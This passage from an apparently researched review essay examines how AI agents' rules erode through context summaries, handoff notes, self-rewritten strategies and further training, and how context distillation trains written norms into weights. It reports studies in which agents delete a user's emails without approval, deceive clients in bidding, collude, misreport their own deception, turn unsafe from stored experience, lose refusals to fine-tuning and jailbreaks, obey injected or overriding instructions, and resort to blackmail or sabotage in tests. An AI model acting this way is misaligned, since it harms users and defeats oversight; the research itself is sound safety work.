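| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

In Chen's experiment, the model that wrote the summary affected the violation rate more than the model that acted on it. Averaged over the three acting models, the rate was 60% with DeepSeek's summaries and 9% with GLM's. Chen concludes that violations follow the writer and not the acting model, but the acting model also made a difference. When both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rules about a third as often as DeepSeek. Each pairing of writer and acting model was run only 15 times.

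Some models rarely broke rules after compaction. In the main experiment, GLM-5.1 broke none and Gemini-3.5-flash broke them in 4% of episodes. GLM's result depended on its own summaries, though. It broke the rules in 53% of runs when it had to rely on DeepSeek's summaries, and its violation rate was 70% when Chen ran it with LangMem, a published software library that manages summaries. An agent that follows rules when it uses its own notes may therefore break them when it inherits notes from another model.

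Summary length also mattered. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

### An inbox and 44 coding sessions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described telling an agent to confirm before acting and then watching it delete her inbox. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation. An agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, a scripted user wrote something like "continue", which did not authorise deletion.

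The agent deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction, but in 30 of them afterwards. The summary dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of those (37%, close to Chen's figure). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%).

When the user restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. This is a weaker result than that of Chen and Ying's group, who eliminated violations by restoring the rule. The rest of the summary may explain the difference. In the session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary had also redescribed the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, so deletion was still the agent's stated task when the user restated the rule.

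Summaries keep more of the rules that real users give to real agents, but they still lose many. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied 44 sessions of people working with the coding agent Claude Code. They had a model list the 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and check which ones the next summary kept. The summaries kept 81%, or about 75% when a second model was used. The summaries lost 6.2% of feature requests, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work (such as pausing for review between phases) and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could touch. The study did not check whether the agents went on to break the lost rules.

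In a larger test by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17% of rules on average. The set-up probably explains much of the gap. The researchers added a one-line rule to a session of about 100,000 tokens, most of it unrelated to the rule, whereas the coders' constraints were about the task they were working on. In sessions of 10,000 tokens, the best methods kept around 90% of rules on one dataset. Writing "This is an important constraint" before the rule also raised retention from 24% to 38% in one configuration.

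### Why prohibitions go first

If a summary omits a feature the user asked for, the agent can often find it again in the code it has already written, but the code doesn't record what the user forbade, such as changing files in a certain folder. Salle and colleagues think that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue, though incorrectly, without the rules.

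Ying and colleagues similarly argue that people and models naturally write progress reports in positive terms, listing what is done, what remains and what to do next. In the rollback task, a summary could say that the service was down and an earlier version was available, and it would seem complete without the line about waiting for approval.

Prohibitions can also weaken while they are still in the context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), agents read eight formatting rules early in a debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of its answers at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. One possible reason is that each answer that meets a requirement leaves an example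 for the next answer to copy, while obeying a ban leaves none. Bullet points are also a strong habit in language models, so a ban on deleting files, which Gamage did not test, might hold up better.

### Rules that survive only as remarks

A summary can mention a rule but no longer present it as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs between separate agents, so their experiment is the closest of these to inheritance. A reviewer finds a reason not to act yet, such as a missing security approval for sharing a document. A model then writes a handoff note, and a different agent chooses an action based only on that note.

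When the note carried the reviewer's finding over directly, the restriction always stayed in force and no agent chose a forbidden action. When a model compressed the finding over a simulated series of handoffs, the restriction lost its force in 97.2% of notes, and agents chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. In one example, the note still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledged that the approval was missing but still asked to send the document.

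Ordinary handoffs may fail much less often, because Sun and colleagues prescribed how the model should transform each finding, told the acting agents to treat a mere caveat as no obstacle, and ran the whole series of compressions within one model response. Their tests of repaired notes are more informative. Agents given a set of 64 damaged notes chose forbidden actions 85.2% of the time, and none did so after the researchers restored the full description of the restriction. In a related test, adding only the word that marked the finding as a stop also eliminated forbidden actions, while adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%. Preserving the command in an inherited rule therefore seems to matter more than preserving the reason for it.

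Telling the acting agent to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but it did not change the note. A later agent that received the note without that instruction would inherit the damaged rule.

Summarising can also introduce norms. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes software that merges an agent's memories and keeps a claim but drops the limits its source placed on it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) describes upgrades of authority, such as when a stored memory turns somebody's suggestion into a standing rule. Belem and colleagues found that paraphrasing also tends to make claims more certain. A lineage could therefore gain norms that nobody set, as well as losing some that its operator did set.

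### Repeated summaries

Repeated summaries lose rules, just as they lost discoveries in Liu's relays. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly compact the instruction files of 20 real agents, asking it each time to halve the length and keep every safety rule word for word. After one round 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds 10%. The first round lost the largest share, while later rounds each kept, on average, about two thirds of the rules that were left.

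In the simple model of selection against copying errors, a norm that survives 53% of rewrites persists only if agents that follow it leave almost twice as many successors as those that don't, and few norms give so large an advantage. However, halving a file of instructions is a severe test, and lineages that cut less from their texts at each rewrite would lose fewer norms.

Salle and colleagues counted losses over many more rounds. Their agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. Although the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary on average, and about two from the tenth. The models differed widely. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out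 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The two GPT models also summarised more often, so they account for most of the late summaries, which makes the average decline look steeper than it would be for a single agent.

This experiment can't show that losing the rules led to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. Chen's shorter series does link repeated summaries to conduct, with violations rising from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

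### Keeping the exact words

The simplest protection is to put a rule where the summariser can't change it. Chen gave three models the same company policies through different channels. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the policy came as a user's instruction, 45 when it came from memory and 33 when it came from a tool. It had no effect when the policy was in a system message that the software preserved. This works for rules that an operator knows in advance, but not for an instruction that a user gives halfway through or a norm that an earlier agent worked out and wrote down.

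A program can also store such rules separately and paste them back, word for word, after every summary. Chen calls this pinning. It brought violations to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% with the full history. Claude Code works partly this way. According to Anthropic, most of the content it loads at the start of a session reloads automatically after compaction. A rule in a reloaded file comes back unchanged, but a rule the user typed later survives only if the summary keeps it.

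Pinning a rule requires a person or program to recognise it and quote it. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message and adds any constraint to a list, which the software appends to the summary. The list kept over 90% of the rules. On two-option questions, where guessing would score 50%, agents with the list chose the compliant answer 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% without it. The small model reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document or a predecessor's notes.

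Zerhoudi and colleagues instead use a classifier to label every line as a constraint, a procedure, a belief, a preference or a past event, and keep the first two kinds word for word. Over five rounds, this preserved 96% of the constraints that the classifier had recognised, but rules phrased as plain statements are easy to miss. For example, "The patient is allergic to penicillin" looks like a fact, though it forbids a prescription. A standard classifier recognised 62% of rules written in this form. Asking whether removing the line could make an action unsafe raised that to 90%.

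In a medical test with 200 cases, the labelling method kept 95.5% of the safety constraints and an ordinary summary by Sonnet 4.6 kept 81.0%. Cutting the text to length kept 93.5%, so much of the labelling method's benefit in this test came from not rewriting the text. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that a planning agent that summarises its instructions before delegating work has the same problem and would need the same protection.

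Shortening the context can lose a rule even when nothing is rewritten. In Chen's comparison, keeping only the newest messages led to violations in 38% of runs, compared with 26% for a model's summary, because the rule was in an old message. Keeping the oldest and newest messages and cutting the middle led to none. Shah and Kathrotia infer that rules disappear because of rewriting, not shortening. They point out that agents solve as many coding problems when old tool output is replaced with placeholders, which shortens the context without rewriting it, as they do with summaries. This evidence is less direct than Chen's because it measures problems solved, not rules kept, and Salle and colleagues note that the original task stayed in the context under both methods.

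In these experiments, agents usually obeyed a rule when they received it word for word, with Wang's inbox the main exception. Norms are therefore lost more through rewriting than through being passed on as text.

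## Do written or trained norms hold better under pressure?

An agent can break a norm that is intact in its context or weights. Four kinds of pressure make this more likely: rewards for breaking the norm, experience that makes it look unnecessary, people or documents that contradict it, and further training. Neither written nor trained norms hold better against all four. The two are also hard to separate, because an agent obeys a written rule only as far as training has taught its model to obey instructions.

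### When breaking the norm pays

Competition can make agents less honest after they rewrite their instructions just once. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. A client describes a job, and two bidders each receive a private profile of their real abilities, costs and timelines. The client sees only what the bidders tell it, while an auditor also sees the profiles and counts deceptive claims. GPT-4o plays both client and auditor. After a session, a bidder reviews it, rewrites its own instructions and bids again.

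The table gives results before and after the rewrite for bidders whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with any deception | Turns with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
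| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |

These agents had no written rule about honesty, only the norm they had learned in training. That norm was already weak, since every model deceived the client in at least 84% of sessions before it rewrote anything. The experiment therefore shows a weak norm getting weaker, and provides little evidence about how a strong one would erode.

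Guiding the rewrite toward honesty helped less than it seemed to. Gemini then won every contract, with deception in only about 40% of its turns. But Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after an unguided rewrite. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as more intense rhetoric, but they define it as the number of deceptive claims, so these agents apparently told more lies in fewer turns.

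The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare alternatives can't displace once a population has adopted it. A single rewrite can't establish that, because no strategies competed over generations. A more informative test had Qwen reuse a strategy from one scenario in nine new ones. It won all nine with a strategy written to deceive and 67% with one written to be honest. If clients can't check what bidders tell them, selection between those two strategies would favour the deceptive one.

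In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a norm against collusion into the weights of Qwen3-8B, then tested it in a game that can reward collusion. The two training methods were GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that GEPA was compared against, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Eight copies of the model played three rounds. An agent that colludes has its capital multiplied by 1.2 if at least t agents collude and by 0.8 if fewer do, while an agent that stays out keeps what it has. Before each new round, every agent sees what the others did and earned.

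With t = 4, untrained agents initially colluded 76.8% of the time, DPO-trained agents 57.1% and GRPO-trained agents 35.7%. Training clearly worked at first, but collusion then rose again. The payoffs explain why. If q is the probability that enough other agents collude, colluding pays when

1.2q + 0.8(1 − q) > 1

which means q > ½. Suppose each of the other seven agents colludes independently with probability p. Colluding then pays once p passes a tipping point that depends on t.

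| Colluders needed (t) | Colluding pays if each other agent colludes with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 8 | 91% |

At t = 4, GRPO brought the agents down to the tipping point, while DPO left them well above it. In one GRPO run, five of the eight agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and the collusion rate fell, often to nearly zero. Agents with the same trained weights therefore kept or lost the norm depending on how many other agents were expected to break it.

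In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, a trained norm held. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some assigned to push it up and the rest to push it down. An agent broke its role if its proposal failed to move the number in the right direction. Violations rose over the rounds for GPT-4.1-mini and for Qwen3-4B without extra training, both of which knew their roles only from the prompt. Violations stayed low for a Qwen3-4B that had also been trained with DPO to keep to its role. This is one of the few cases where the same model faced the same pressure with and without training on the norm.

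### When experience makes the norm look unnecessary

An agent's record of past successes can override its training. Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool for mathematics, then gave it easy problems that it could solve without one. A correct answer earned 1.2 units of reward on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one, minus 0.7 for using the tool or 0.2 for reasoning alone. Using the tool therefore lowers the net reward by 0.5 units on an easy problem that the model can solve either way, but raises the expected reward on a hard one if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. The agents kept a history of their choices and rewards in context, and the researchers tested them on hard problems as that history grew.

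| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before → after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

Training had raised tool use by 12 to 14 points. After five rounds, the GRPO model used the tool less often than the untrained model, and both trained models were slightly less accurate than the untrained one. Han and colleagues describe this as the erosion of alignment, but no weights changed during the test, so with an empty history the same network would go back to using the tool 57% of the time. A habit of using a tool is also very different from a safety rule.

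Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured refusals directly for both written strategies and trained weights. To test written strategies, they had a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software problems for three rounds and distill strategies from its attempts. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. For the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor succeeded.

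Shao and colleagues measured how trained safety norms changed under Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and trains itself on its attempts to solve them. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Safety scores declined gradually, although the self-made training data contained nothing openly harmful.

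In a separate test, a customer-service agent on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated requests and stored its experiences in memory. It stayed safe until round 60, then abruptly became unsafe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings.

These experiments can't support the conclusion that norms fail suddenly in text and slowly in weights, because the models differed in size by a factor of up to about 70 and learned from different tasks. The tests differed too. One counted refusals to write harmful code, another counted safe answers to general harmful requests, and the customer-service test had only ten queries at each checkpoint. Three rounds of note-taking and 200 training steps are not comparable amounts of experience either. One of the self-trained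 models was a base model, without the usual later training as an assistant, so it probably refused fewer requests to begin with. In a controlled comparison, researchers would give one model a set of experiences, turn them into notes for one copy and training data for another, and test both copies in the same way.

The memory results show that an agent can pick up a harmful rule from records that don't contain it. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings. In the medical case, reassurance had earned good feedback, so the agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved safely in every case without the history, but such models made harmful choices in more than 60% of cases when they had it.

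### When someone argues or gives a different order

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) compared a written and a trained version of the same norm, which was to keep a correct answer when someone argues against it. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer over four turns. The written version was a system prompt that told the model to resist persuasion. For the trained version, they fine-tuned each model on 400 examples of questions on which models had given in. The scores show how often persuasion failed to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the last two columns, the models also had to state how confident they were.

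| Model | No defence | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Prompt, with confidence | Fine-tuning, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 90.3% | 98.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% | 20.5% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% | 34.4% | 17.3% |
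| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 14.4% | 30.5% |

In the ordinary test, the prompt did better for three models and fine-tuning for the other three. Asking for confidence, a small change of format, reversed the order for Mistral, Llama 3.2-3B and the larger Qwen model. Mistral's resistance fell by 28 points with fine-tuning but barely changed with the prompt. Huang and colleagues used older models and very little training data, so the table compares a good prompt with much lighter training than AI companies use for their models' safety norms.

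How well a written norm withstands a direct contradiction depends on the model. Mu, Lu and colleagues (February 2025) found that models struggled even when nothing contradicted their instructions. As the number of if-then rules in a system prompt rose from one to 20, the share of tests passed by models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 fell close to zero. The real system prompts they collected contained about five rules on average.

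Strong models had become much more reliable by mid-2026. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on two kinds of conflict. In one, a user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In the other, a web page, email or file that the agent reads contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's task. The table shows how often models followed the higher-priority instruction.

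| Model | User contradicts system prompt | Retrieved text contradicts user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The wording of the rule also mattered. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%, and Qwen's rose from 33.1% to 70.6%. A rewrite that kept a rule but dropped such a clause could therefore reduce compliance considerably.

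The second kind of conflict complicates text inheritance because a successor often reads its predecessor's notes through a tool, as it would read a web page. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in retrieved text is safer against planted instructions, but it may also ignore a genuine rule from its predecessor. An operator can avoid this by moving inherited norms into the system prompt.

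Even the system prompt gives weak protection in some models. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, such as different ways of capitalising a field name. They varied where each instruction appeared but not its wording. When the operator's instruction came first, in the system message, every Qwen model usually followed later instructions over it. Qwen3-14B followed the operator in 6% of conflicts, or 17% with its reasoning mode on. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank system messages above user messages, and they mostly followed the operator when the task involved an action such as calling a tool.

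Order had the opposite effect within a single message, where agents followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time. So an agent may follow a norm at the top of a notes file over a contradictory line further down, but still abandon it if the next message contradicts it. An operator would rarely learn of the conflict from the agent's replies. By Laddha and colleagues' keyword count, at most 2.9% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

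The contrast between Qwen and gpt-oss suggests that giving priority to written rules is itself a trained norm. A company that pastes the same rule into every agent's system prompt still depends on the developer having trained the model to follow it.

### When the model is trained further

Further training can easily remove trained refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, though less. The second result matters more for inheritance, because a developer who trains each generation on ordinary work could weaken refusals without intending to.

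Later work confirms that training on harmless data can make a model less safe, but how much depends on the amount and method of training. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods on the same subject matter, including school mathematics, engineering and law, then tested the models with five jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the methods hardly differed in safety. From about 200,000 tokens the differences grew, and Llama 3.1-8B became most vulnerable under direct preference optimization (DPO) and ordinary fine-tuning.

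Two methods limited the loss on mathematics at 800,000 tokens. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a term that favours safe answers over unsafe ones. With it, 8.7% of attacks succeeded, but the model solved only 60.0% of the problems. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model connects the behaviour with the request. With this method, 9.3% of attacks succeeded and the model solved 73.5% of the problems. ORPO may have worked partly because its safe and unsafe examples gave the model repeated practice in the norm, but DPO also used such pairs and did worse.

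The results are less clear when averaged over all amounts of training. On mathematics, 8.5% of attacks succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning, a lower rate than for four of the five alternatives. In the other three subjects, the rates for all six methods fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. The evidence against ordinary fine-tuning therefore comes mainly from long training runs. A lineage also accumulates long training if each generation starts from the last one's weights. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that regularisation, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting behaviour, also slowed the loss of resistance to attacks in long runs.

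Further training can't change the wording of a rule in a system prompt, but it can change how the model responds to that wording.

### Undoing the damage

An altered text is easier to repair than altered weights. An operator can compare a strategy with the previous version line by line, find the clause that changed and restore the old one while keeping everything else the agent has learned. In Shao and colleagues' customer-service test, the problem could be traced through the logs to a single refund. Comparing two weight files does not show which norm changed or what caused the change.

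*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to text as reversible and changes to weights as impossible to roll back precisely. The claim about weights is true of attempts to undo a change with more training. Going back to a saved copy or removing a low-rank adapter restores the old weights exactly, but the agent also loses every useful skill it has gained since.

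Shao and colleagues tried to repair both written strategies and trained weights without reverting to an earlier version, but each repair only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its stored strategies as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training after self-training raised a model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. An operator could restore the coding agent's original 99.4% refusal rate by deleting the strategies, because its weights had never changed.

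Both kinds of repair depend on somebody noticing the problem. A harmful lesson in a text may look like sensible advice, and the thousands of notes that a large group of agents produces may go unread. A change in weights shows up only in tests of behaviour. The agents' own reports are unreliable. In the bidding experiment, agents recognised all of their deception after an unguided or honesty-guided rewrite, but after a rewrite that encouraged deception, Gemini recognised 67% of it and Qwen 70%.

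### Does such selection happen outside experiments?

In all these studies, researchers set the payoffs or chose the training data. Researchers writing in the journal *PNAS* disagree about whether AI systems will come under selection that nobody controls. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They are partly concerned about Lamarckian inheritance. According to a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for random mutations. The three recommend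 complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate how close this danger is. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich had already answered the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They compare present AI to domesticated animals, whose breeding people control, and contrast that control with blind evolution. In his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that selection alone doesn't make AI selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

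The two sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle supports acting early without showing that the danger is near.

Boudry's distinction is useful, but human control over reproduction doesn't by itself protect a norm. In the arithmetic market, the experimenters controlled every birth and death, yet their agents still became nearly useless at arithmetic when only the cost of tokens counted. A company could unintentionally breed out a safety rule in the same way.

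It is also hard to tell when a company has become a breeder. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without measurable thresholds, and propose assessing whether the whole system around a model can evolve. Lewontin's three conditions are easy to meet, so a company that passes on its best-performing agents' notes may already be breeding agents, even if it considers this ordinary maintenance.

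## Can a written norm be trained into the weights?

A developer can move a written norm into a model's weights by context distillation, which trains the model to act without the text as it would with the text in its context. The norm then no longer depends on anyone copying, summarising or reloading the text. However, nobody can read or edit the norm in the weights, and the model may learn a slightly different rule from the written one.

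### How context distillation works

Suppose a developer wants agents to ask a person before deleting files, even when no instruction tells them to. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect requests that the rule might affect, such as "free up some space on this disk".
2. Put the rule in the model's context and record how the model answers each request.
3. Delete the rule from the records, leaving only the requests and the answers.
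4. Train a copy of the model to give those answers to the requests alone.

Training reduces the divergence

D = Σ p(y | norm, x; w₀) log [p(y | norm, x; w₀) / p(y | x; w)]

where x is a request, the sum runs over the possible answers y, w₀ stands for the original weights and w for the new ones. D is zero when the new model without the rule is exactly as likely to give each answer as the original was with it. For example, suppose the original model asks first 99% of the time with the rule and 40% of the time without it. D starts at 0.86 and falls to 0.07 once the new model asks 90% of the time. If none of the requests involve files, the copy has almost nothing to learn about deletion.

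Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation, partly to free the space that a prompt takes up in the context. Their prompt was 14 conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They explain why training on the prompt's own text has a different effect. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context predicts 64 next, but a model trained on that list doesn't immediately predict 64. By the same logic, training on the sentence "ask before deleting files" would make a model more likely to write the sentence, but not necessarily more likely to ask. Context distillation reduced toxic language about as much as the prompt did, though people who chatted with both versions slightly preferred the prompted one.

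Context distillation is like distillation between models, except that the teacher and student start with the same weights and only the teacher sees the prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) also uses it to train a model to give answers without the written reasoning it first used to reach them.

In the four steps above, the copy learns from the prompted model's answers, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore had the copy write the answers during training. The prompted model calculates how likely it would have been to write each word, and training makes the copy less likely to write words that the prompted model would rarely write. This swaps the two distributions in the formula. The divergence in the deletion example then starts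 at 2.09 instead of 0.86, because the swapped version heavily penalises conduct that the prompted model almost never shows. That should suit prohibitions, although the paper's tests measured accuracy.

Ye and colleagues distilled prompts for answering medical questions and for recognising harmful posts into three small models. In all six cases, the distilled model scored 4.3 to 13.6 points higher than the original model with the prompt in its context. Practice may explain part of that lead, since the distilled models answered thousands of similar questions in training, although they never saw the correct answers.

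Keeping the written copy as a backup can reduce accuracy. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the original prompts back after distillation, and accuracy clearly fell in 8 of 14 set-ups. Ordinary distillation controls only how the model answers without the prompt, so the way it responds to the prompt can change unnoticed. The researchers added a penalty for answering differently with the prompt than without it. Fewer correct answers then became wrong when the prompt was restored in 12 of the 14 set-ups, and the average rate of these reversals fell by 7.2 percentage points.

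### How companies train on written principles

OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, follows the same steps but keeps the model's reasoning in the training data. According to *Deliberative alignment*, developers insert the relevant part of a safety policy into the system prompt, have the model answer, and remove the system prompt before training on the results. The recorded reasoning refers to the policy, so the model learns to recall and apply the policy as well as to give the right answer. OpenAI (2025) used the method in its o3-mini model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a variant in which a weaker model learns from reasoning written by a stronger one. It traces unsafe behaviour in the trained models to the base model.

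Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a long description of the values it wants Claude to have, which it published in January 2026. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself uses the text to produce training data for later versions, including documents about the constitution, conversations, model answers and rankings of answers. Each version therefore helps train the text into the next version's weights. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the text.

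In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how well several such methods work. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When they regenerated the transcripts with a short statement of values in the system prompt, and removed the statement before training, the rate fell to about 3%.

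The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, so the actions alone can't explain the difference. The model explained its ethical reasons more often when the statement was in its context, and Kutasov and colleagues think the copy learned from those explanations. But in the handoff notes that Sun and colleagues repaired, restoring the command mattered more than restoring the reason.

Models trained on situations close to the test also learned a narrower norm than their test scores suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The best training data instead showed Claude advising users who faced ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the model trained on it also did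 better on a broader assessment.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the norm also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating.

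### Does a trained norm outlast an instruction to drop it?

Trained character traits usually survive such an instruction better than prompted ones. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote constitutions for 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, with about ten first-person statements in each constitution. A larger model answered questions with the constitution in its context, and a small model answered them without it. Direct preference optimisation then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers over its own. Finally, the small model wrote descriptions of its own character and conversations with itself, and was trained on those.

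Maiya and colleagues then tried eight added instructions on 500 questions. One told the model to ignore any role-play and respond in line with its "real identity". A classifier guessed the persona from each answer. Models that had the persona only in their system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The fully trained versions kept their personas best on average across the three models tested.

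This is good evidence that training changes a model's default character, but weaker evidence that a model will keep following a trained norm when told not to. A prompted model told to be its real self has to drop the persona to comply, but a trained model can comply by keeping it. In addition, most of the personas are styles of speech, which are easier to detect than a rule that matters only occasionally.

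The extra training on the model's own writing helped in a different test. The original model gave the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model had to continue when the user asked for more. A score of 1 means the classifier always identified the persona. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.79 without the extra training and 0.95 with it, and Qwen 2.5 7B's score rose from 0.66 to 0.86.

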